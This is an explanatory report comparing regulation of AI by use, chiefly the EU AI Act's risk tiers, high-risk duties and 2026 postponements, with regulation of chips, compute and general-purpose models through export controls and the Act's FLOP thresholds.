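# Regulating AI by use or by building block: the EU AI Act and national security controls compared

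## What it means to regulate uses or building blocks

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by its uses or by its building blocks. Application-focused regulation depends on what people do with AI. For example, an employer who lets software rank job applicants takes on duties that a novelist using similar software does not. The main example of this approach is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024. Building-block regulation applies before anyone has chosen a use, to the chips, computing power and trained models that go into AI products. Its main example is the US export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips since late 2022 on national security grounds. The EU and the United States each use both approaches, since the AI Act also has rules for models and several US states regulate uses.

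### One product, taken apart

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a chatbot to recruit warehouse staff. Applicants type answers to its questions, and the software ranks them for the personnel department. The use is ranking job applicants, and the supermarket controls it. Its managers decide whether to rely on the ranking, whether a person checks it, and what happens to the applicants at the bottom. Under the AI Act, the supermarket is the "deployer".

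The supermarket probably bought the chatbot from a vendor, which the Act calls the provider. The vendor sells an AI system, which consists of a chat window, instructions about which questions to ask, a scoring scheme, a database of answers, and at least one underlying AI model. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for legislators, names HireVue and Pymetrics as companies that screen applicants.

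The model is the trained program. It starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful values. During training, a computer runs examples through it (mostly text, for a language model), measures how far the output is from the example, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

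Few vendors of hiring software would train a large model themselves. A vendor can rent one from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, sending each applicant's answers to the developer's servers and getting text back. The developer can cut off a vendor that relies on its servers, but not one that has downloaded an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy.

Training an AI model takes computing power, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Large training runs use 10^25 FLOP or more. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take over 300 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days. Developers therefore use data centres with thousands of chips, and some of these centres are visible in satellite images. Many developers rent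 this capacity from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, which bill by usage and so already measure how much each customer consumes.

Even fewer companies supply the chips. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips. The leading factories print these chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The primer's full list has seven stages, because it also includes suppliers of training data, the platforms that distribute AI output (marketplaces, social networks) and end users. One company can operate at several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, owns a huge store of data in YouTube, trains models and sells applications.

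Moving up the supply chain from the supermarket to ASML, a regulator has fewer companies to watch, but those companies know less about how the technology is used. The supermarket knows that it is ranking applicants. Nvidia doesn't know what its chips are being used for, and the same chip may be running a climate model an hour later. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that rules become blunter the further upstream they apply, since a limit on chip sales holds back medical research as much as weapons design. They say governments accept this because rules on uses work when there is an identifiable defendant within reach of the courts, and foreign armies and anonymous criminals are beyond that reach. For such actors, a bottleneck in the supply of chips may be the only thing a government can control.

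Before AI, lawyers had a version of this argument over whether law should be "technology-neutral", governing activities and their consequences, or "technology-specific", governing particular techniques. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) favors the neutral approach and cites legislation on modified crops. The legislation targeted recombinant DNA, one method of altering genes, and developers moved to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. They still got altered crops with commercially useful traits, and the law did not cover them. A rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute gives developers a similar incentive to get the results they want by methods the rule does not cover.

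### Three waves

In October 2025, two doctoral researchers, Sacha Alanoca of Stanford and Maroussia Lévesque of Harvard, brought the contrast between regulating uses and regulating building blocks to general readers in a Guardian opinion article, *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI*. Alanoca and Lévesque (2025) argued that the US was still regulating AI, and described federal policy as "light touch at the surface, iron grip at the core." Vice President JD Vance had praised a "deregulatory flavor" in AI policy, and Congress had considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But the Biden administration had restricted China's access to chips, and the Trump administration was negotiating chip deals with countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

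The article groups the world's AI rules into three waves. The EU and others began by regulating applications, out of concern about discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage. The United States and China followed with rules on building blocks, out of what the article calls a national security mindset, aiming to keep a military advantage and to stop malicious actors from using AI to acquire nuclear weapons or spread fake news. In the wave now emerging, countries address social and security concerns together. The two authors think this hybrid works better, partly because it avoids duplication.

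The observation about Washington is right, but easy to miss because the rules have titles like "Implementation of Additional Export Controls". The order of the waves is less certain, since applications came first only if one counts from April 2021, when the first draft of the AI Act appeared. The US chip controls date from late 2022. China's measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, as China Daily reports, and its rules on recommendation algorithms go back to 2021. The AI Act came into force a year after the measures on generative AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records that Regulation 2026/1744 then changed the timetable for several of the Act's high-risk duties. The EU postponed the duties for hiring software, among others, and they do not apply yet.

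That draft dealt with applications, banning some and putting strict requirements on others. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), an academic taxonomy of AI laws, generative AI spread rapidly from late 2022, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, and they added duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act is therefore the main example of both the application wave and the hybrid wave. Canada and Brazil also changed their bills to add duties for general-purpose models.

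The article also cites controls on model weights under Biden as an American example, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule that contained them. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the government first applied an export control to an AI model in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, and it soon reversed the order. The article's waves are therefore more useful as a classification than as a history.

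### Which layer, and for what purpose

Even as a classification, the split between uses and building blocks mixes the question of which layer a rule applies to with the question of what the government wants it to achieve. The Guardian article pairs uses with rights and building blocks with security. Those pairings are common, but a government can also regulate a model to protect the public from accidents, or forbid a use because it fears espionage. Separating the two questions gives four combinations of layer and aim.

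| | Purpose: rights and safety | Purpose: national security |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule applies to a use** | AI Act duties for systems that screen job applicants (postponed); Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring | US Space Force's temporary ban on generative AI (2023), an internal order |
| **Rule applies to a building block** | AI Act duties for general-purpose models; California's SB 53 on the most advanced models | US export controls on AI chips; China's filing of generative models, whose main aim is content control |

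Rules on building blocks at the same depth of the supply chain can place very different burdens on a company, depending on whether the government wants to see what the company is doing or to keep its product from someone else. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the companies that build on them and address copyright, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report a safety incident or to follow its own safety framework. Chip controls, by contrast, determine who may have the chips at all.

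The upper right cell is nearly empty. The Space Force's ban is a weak example of regulation because it bound only its own personnel. One reason for the gap is that the broadest civil AI laws exclude military and related uses, as the Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) points out. Governments do write rules for AI in defence, but largely apart from the civil debate. Some US export rules depend on an item's "end use", including one Alanoca and Lévesque cite with "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use" in its title. That rule does not belong in this cell, because the use it covers is building a supercomputer or making chips, several layers below uses such as ranking applicants or choosing targets.

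China's rule is the hardest to classify. A provider must pass a security assessment and file with the national internet regulator before offering the public in China a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise people. The assessment covers content as well as national security. The duty formally applies to services offered to the public, but in practice it works much like a rule on models, because an application that only calls an already filed model skips the national filing and registers with a local office. Products already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

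Beijing's filings also indicate that a provider need not commit to one use to file a model. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 121 of the city's 201 filed models as general-purpose and 80 as specific to an industry. Filing also extends well beyond a few large companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives a national total of 796 filed services and 481 registered applications at the end of February 2026. By the end of October, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's notice of new filings for September and October.

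The filing is in the security column because the Guardian article puts it there and Chinese regulators treat control of online information as a security matter. Treating censorship as a separate purpose would require a third column.

### Two contrasts that sound similar

Writers on AI law also divide it into horizontal and sectoral rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a horizontal instrument as one that is specifically about AI and applies to AI systems or models in any field. Sectoral rules govern a field such as employment or medicine and cover AI along with everything else in that field. The classification depends on what a rule is about rather than who issues it, so a banking regulator could issue a horizontal instrument.

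Whether a law is horizontal or context-specific is a separate question from whether it regulates uses or building blocks, and confusing the two makes the literature look contradictory. Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, treats the AI Act as the model of a horizontal law and contrasts it with "context-specific" regulation, which follows particular uses. The Act can also be described as the leading law on uses, and both descriptions are correct. It is horizontal because it applies a uniform package of requirements, and it regulates uses because a system's intended use determines whether those requirements apply.

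Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, has also been classified in two ways, because it did two different things. Park calls it context-specific because it gave separate agencies tasks in their own domains. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* calls it technology-focused because it required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

The other related distinction is timing. Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs, through licences, tests or assessments, while ex post rules apply afterwards, through lawsuits or orders to take content down. Both kinds exist at more than one layer. For uses, the AI Act will require the vendor of the hiring chatbot to assess it before putting it on the market, and a rejected applicant might sue for discrimination afterwards. For models, China requires a filing before release, and California can sue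 developers after they fail to report.

Curl and Rozenshtein would choose between preventing harm and responding to it afterwards based on the kind of harm. Prevention is worth more where damage is fast or irreversible, but it requires regulators to predict what will go wrong, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. Waiting lets regulators learn from actual cases, but only after people have been harmed. This is a drawback for the warehouse applicants, since each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit even if the software has treated thousands of them unfairly. Governments have a more practical reason to act early on chips and weights, because they have little chance of getting them back once a chip has reached a foreign buyer or a developer has published its weights.

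## How the EU AI Act sorts AI by use

The rules for the supermarket's hiring chatbot depend on what its vendor sells it to do. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as shown in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The full definition is in law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These rules don't depend on the size of the underlying model, so the maker of a small program that ranks job applicants has heavier duties than the maker of a large one that recommends films.

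The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. In the law, these correspond to banned practices, a list of high-risk systems, a few duties to inform people, and everything else. The levels can overlap, since the provider of a high-risk system may also have to inform people.

### Bans, duties to inform and everything else

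Article 5 bans nine practices, eight of them since 2 February 2025. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predictions of crime based only on profiling, and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Nobody may use AI to infer people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, or to deduce their race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, apart from a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim. The ninth ban, on tools for making sexual deepfakes, took effect on 2 December 2026.

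Several of these bans cover a technique only in a particular setting. Article 5 applies when police scan faces on a street in real time, but if they search recorded footage afterwards, the system is high-risk. A phone that checks its owner's face is in neither category, because the Act treats confirming a claimed identity differently from picking a stranger out of a database.

Article 50 sets out the duties to inform and has applied since 2 August 2026. A chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, and those with products already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. Organisations must also disclose any deepfakes they publish,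 and any AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The vendor in the warehouse example must therefore already let applicants know that a machine is asking the questions.

Most AI systems, including spam filters and video games, are on none of these lists. The Act requires very little of their makers and professional users beyond supporting their staff's "AI literacy". It originally required companies to aim for a sufficient level of literacy, but since July 2026 they need only take measures to support its development and do not have to guarantee any individual's level.

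### Two routes to high risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the decisions it contributes to.

The product route uses Annex I, a list of existing EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must require an assessment by an outside body before sale. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans will usually meet both conditions.

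Annex I has two sections. Section A now contains eleven laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to these products, and the body that assesses each product also checks that it meets them. Section B covers aircraft, cars and trains, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the EU is to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules. In July 2026, the EU moved machinery from Section A to Section B through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

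The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". AI that only provides convenience, automation or better performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that predicts rush hours to shorten the wait for a lift is therefore excluded, unless a fault in it could hurt passengers.

The other route uses Annex III, which lists eight areas and specific uses within each. This table condenses the list in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

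| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education | Admissions, marking, choosing a student's level of education, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; decisions on terms, promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring workers |
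| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, individual credit scores, pricing of life and health insurance, sorting of emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone becomes a victim or an offender, lie detection, weighing evidence, profiling during investigations |
| Migration and borders | Lie detection, risk assessment of travellers, examining visa and asylum applications, identifying people |
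| Justice and democracy | Assisting courts, influencing elections |

A system can operate in one of these areas without being high-risk. Software that rates companies' creditworthiness is not on the list, because the credit entry covers only individuals. According to the draft, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is not engaged in law enforcement, because it is meeting its own legal obligations and nobody has delegated police work to it. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission reviews it every year and can add uses through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

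The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also missed Article 6's deadline of 2 February 2026, publishing the draft on 19 May.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software in these areas does nothing more than file documents. Article 6(3) therefore exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, which it takes to be the case if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

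- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents to another format or detecting duplicates;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording;
- it looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

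All four exemptions cover software that does not affect the substance of a decision about someone. The European Commission interprets them narrowly. For example, labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement, so software that does this is not performing a procedural task. A provider also cannot split a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules and claim the exemption for each, because the draft treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

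A system also stays on the list when a person makes the final decision, such as a recruiter who can ignore the software's advice. Human oversight doesn't change what the system is for, and the Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. All AI processing is automated, so in practice the question is whether the system evaluates individuals. Profiling is itself a judgement about a person, so it falls outside an exemption meant for software that plays no part in the judgement. Merely grouping people by age or height need not be profiling if no conclusion about them follows.

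The draft applies this strictly. In one example, an employer uses AI to spot departures from its usual hiring practice, which would normally meet the condition about patterns in past decisions. But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the system is high-risk even though it profiles recruiters, not applicants.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to national authorities on request. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a post on the legal blog Data Protection Report, the assessment must also explain why the system does not perform profiling.

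### What providers and deployers must do

A provider of a high-risk system has to meet seven sets of requirements, in Articles 9 to 15:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** Identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them, test the system, and keep doing so for as long as it is in use.
- **Data (Article 10).** Use training and test data that are relevant and representative enough for the purpose, and look for bias in them.
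- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Describe the system in enough detail for an authority to check it. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.
- **Logs (Article 12).** Build the system so that it automatically records events.
- **Instructions (Article 13).** Tell deployers what the system can do, how accurate it is and where it fails.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** Design the system so that a person can understand its output, disregard it and stop it.
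- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** Reach a suitable level of each and maintain it.

The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and correction. Before sale, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks it against the requirements. Providers do this assessment themselves in seven of the eight Annex III areas. In the eighth, biometrics, an outside body must do it unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. Providers of Annex III systems also register them in the EU database. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents, including deaths,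 injuries and breaches of fundamental rights law.

Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data they control suit its purpose. They must watch for problems, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and keep the logs for at least six months. Employers must tell their workers before using a high-risk system on them. Public bodies, along with banks and insurers that use certain Annex III systems, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

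### A CV-screening tool, step by step

Suppose the supermarket's vendor replaces the chatbot with a tool that reads CVs. The tool sends each CV and the job description to a rented model, which returns a score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence explanation. Recruiters see the twenty highest-scoring CVs first and can scroll down to the rest.

The tiers apply only if the tool is an AI system. Under Article 3, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as scores, as this tool does. A spreadsheet that rejects everyone without a forklift licence probably does not qualify, because it only applies a rule a person wrote.

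Article 5 doesn't ban the tool. It might ban a video version that judged applicants' enthusiasm from their faces, because it prohibits inferring emotions in the workplace and the Commission says "workplace" should be read broadly.

Annex III clearly covers software that ranks job applicants. Its employment entry includes software that analyses and filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives ranking tools as its first example of a high-risk system. The software is covered even though recruiters can override its scores, because the scores remain a main input to their decision.

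The tool does not qualify for the exemption either. A score is a judgement about a particular applicant, so it goes beyond a procedural or preparatory task. The tool also profiles applicants, because it processes personal data to predict how well they would do a job, so it would not qualify even if it met one of the four conditions.

The roles are the same as for the chatbot. The vendor is the provider because it sells the tool under its own name. This would be true even if it had no office in Europe, since the Act covers anyone who puts a system on the EU market. The developer of the rented model is neither provider nor deployer of the CV tool, though it has its own duties for the model.

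The vendor must now show that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15, and the bought-in model makes this harder. It can test the tool on CVs that resemble those of real warehouse applicants and compare the scores of men and women, or of people with and without gaps in their employment. The Omnibus allows it to process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, if other data would not suffice and it deletes the sensitive data afterwards. But it cannot examine the data that the developer used to train the model. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a component commits to giving the provider, here the vendor, the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. A small vendor would probably struggle to get such an agreement from a developer whose weights it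 had only downloaded.

Once satisfied that the tool complies, the vendor signs its declaration, adds the CE mark, registers the tool and can begin selling it without any outside body having reviewed it.

The supermarket must train the recruiters who oversee the scores. It must also keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. It does not have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, although a city council using the same tool would. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the supermarket to explain what role the system played in the decision.

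### Changing the purpose

The vendor could use the same rented model for other jobs. Most of the cases in this table come from the Commission's examples.

| What the tool does | Status under the Act |
|---|---|
| Scores and ranks CVs for the employer | High-risk |
| Copies qualifications and dates from CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Exempt, but the vendor must document and register it |
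| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills | Exempt, with the same paperwork |
| Works out the required skills itself and writes the description | High-risk |
| Advises applicants on how to improve their own CVs | Outside Annex III |

The CV adviser may affect who gets an interview as much as some high-risk tools do. It is not on the high-risk list because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

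The searchable database is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The European Commission exempts it because it only organises information. But the draft also treats a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and it returns a shortlist of matching people. A database that puts the closest matches at the top has begun to rank candidates, and the draft does not specify when search results become a shortlist.

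Customers can also change a system's purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on all of a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. If the supermarket cancels its contract with the vendor and sets up a general office assistant to rank CVs, it could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system, responsible for risk management, documentation and the conformity assessment. It is less clear whether pasting a few CVs into a chat window changes a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

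The assistant's maker, as the original provider, would normally have to give the supermarket technical documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. The Omnibus kept an exception for providers that have clearly specified that nobody may turn their system into a high-risk one. If the maker had done this, the supermarket would still have all the duties but no right to the documents it needs to carry them out.

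If the maker has set no such limits, the assistant would be high-risk from the start under the draft, and its maker would be the provider. When a system is presented as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat its intended purpose as including the high-risk uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding hiring uses in the terms of service would not change this if the advertising showed a recruiter sorting CVs.

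This reading is bold because the Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. It would also bring many general-purpose assistants into the high-risk tier unless their makers restricted them consistently. But it closes an obvious loophole, since a company could otherwise avoid the high-risk rules by not saying what its product was for.

### The postponed timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and a year later to Annex I systems, such as medical devices. The Omnibus delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

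Sources give different dates for its adoption. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, records Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June, signature on 8 July and publication on 24 July. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the resolution itself, also gives 16 June, so the May date appears to be a mistake.

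The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure or test for a CV-ranking tool. European standards bodies are supposed to supply such details. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the matching requirement. Without standards, each provider has to decide what "appropriate" means without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

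According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. According to the Omnibus, member states were also at fault for being slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act relies on.

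The new dates are fixed, so the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 whether or not the remaining standards are ready. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same type and model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A vendor therefore has a reason to launch its CV tool before December 2027. It is uncertain how long the exemption would last, because AI products change often, and replacing the rented model with a newer one might well count as a significant change.

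The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. This is about right for the CV vendor, since Articles 9 to 15 will require nearly the same work as before, only later. Manufacturers got more relief from the narrower definition of a safety component and the special treatment of machinery, and the Commission must also identify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements it can limit because a product law already gives equal protection.

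### Legal categories or measured risk

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, makes a more basic objection in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He agrees that the law should regulate AI according to risk, but argues that important parts of the Act do not. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody measures either one to decide a system's tier. Legislators fixed the categories in advance, on limited evidence and without weighing benefits against harms.

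The objection applies to the CV tool, which would still be high-risk even if careful tests showed that it discriminated less than the supermarket's recruiters do. It would be subject to the same duties as a competitor's untested tool. The spreadsheet that rejects everyone without a forklift licence could turn away more suitable people than either tool, but it would probably not come under the Act at all.

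The exemption in Article 6(3) also relies on categories. It refers to systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but under the draft guidelines the only test is whether a system meets one of four conditions. A system that does is exempt even if some risk remains. Conversely, the profiling rule makes a system high-risk however small the danger. This reliance on categories supports Ebers's description of the Act.

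The usual defence of fixed categories is that they are predictable. A vendor can find out before writing any code that a tool for ranking job applicants will be high-risk, and the answer is the same in all 27 member states. Tiers based on measured risk would need an agreed way to measure it, and none exists for discrimination in hiring. The result could also differ between customers, since a tool that works well for a supermarket's warehouse may do badly for a hospital. The vendor would have to do most of the measuring and would have an interest in a low figure. The Act requires measurement only after a system is classified as high-risk, when the provider must assess and test it under Article 9.

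This reply is convincing for clear cases such as the CV-ranking tool, but weaker near the boundaries. The Commission's draft guidance on Annex III alone runs to more than 140 pages and still leaves the line between a search and a shortlist unclear. Ebers himself thinks the EU can fix much of this without rewriting the Act, through guidelines and the Commission's powers to amend the lists. The Commission can add to the exemption's conditions when it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that systems on the list pose no significant risk. It could look for such evidence in the register of exempt systems. Each entry will still show which condition the provider has claimed, but the Omnibus removed the short summary of the provider's reasons.

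## How the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models

Sorting AI by intended use does not work for the rented model behind the CV tool. Its developer also sells it for writing essays, fixing code and answering customers' questions, so the model has no single purpose that could place it in a tier. Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the Commission's original proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added a chapter that attaches duties to the general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) itself, however it is later used.

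These building-block rules took effect before most of the rules on uses. Developers of GPAI models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The rules cover any model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based, according to the guide at artificialintelligenceact.eu. They also cover models that developers offer only inside their own chatbots.

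### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act's definition of a GPAI model relies on the vague phrase "significant generality", so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a numerical threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language. Smaller versions made from a larger GPAI model also count, according to a law firm's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

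The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives every provider of such a model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting notices by which rights holders forbid the mining of their work;
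- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The second duty entitles the CV tool's vendor to learn what kinds of data were used to build the model and where the model tends to fail, but not to see the data itself.

Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, who holds the documentation and deals with the authorities.

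Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Many open-weight models don't meet this test, for example because their licences forbid commercial use. Even a developer that qualifies must have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and it loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. The exemption makes sense for the authorities, who can download the model and examine it. It is less helpful to the CV vendor, because an exempt developer doesn't have to explain the model's weaknesses to the vendor.

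### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" only for dangers specific to the most capable GPAI models, such as threats to public health or security that could spread widely through the products built on them. Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. This last duty overlaps with the concerns behind export controls, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

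The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, supplies much of the detail missing from Article 55, such as which risks to test for and how many days a developer has to report an incident. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI providers, and its safety and security chapter is for systemic-risk models only. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to examine four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It also agrees to write down in advance how much risk it will accept, and to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. It has two days to make a first report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure,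 and fifteen days if the model is involved in serious harm to someone's health.

The Code also covers a company's internal organisation. Commitment 8 requires each signatory to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a detailed checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries.

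Signing the code of practice is voluntary. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed, although in 2025 Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signatories do not get the legal presumption of conformity that harmonised standards provide. As of October 2026, according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models.

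*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Carey's objection that the Act leaves private companies to define important parts of the risk. This is largely true of the Code, which fixes the four dangers but lets each developer decide how much danger is acceptable. Two developers could therefore set different limits for equally capable models.

### The 10^25 line

A model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, under *Article 51* a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

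Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of its training text can estimate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how to change the parameters to improve the predictions, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those are counted.

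| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | Just below the 10^23 mark for GPAI models |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | GPAI model, below the systemic-risk line |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Above the systemic-risk line |

The larger two are close to the sizes of models Meta released in 2024. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the Act's compute threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

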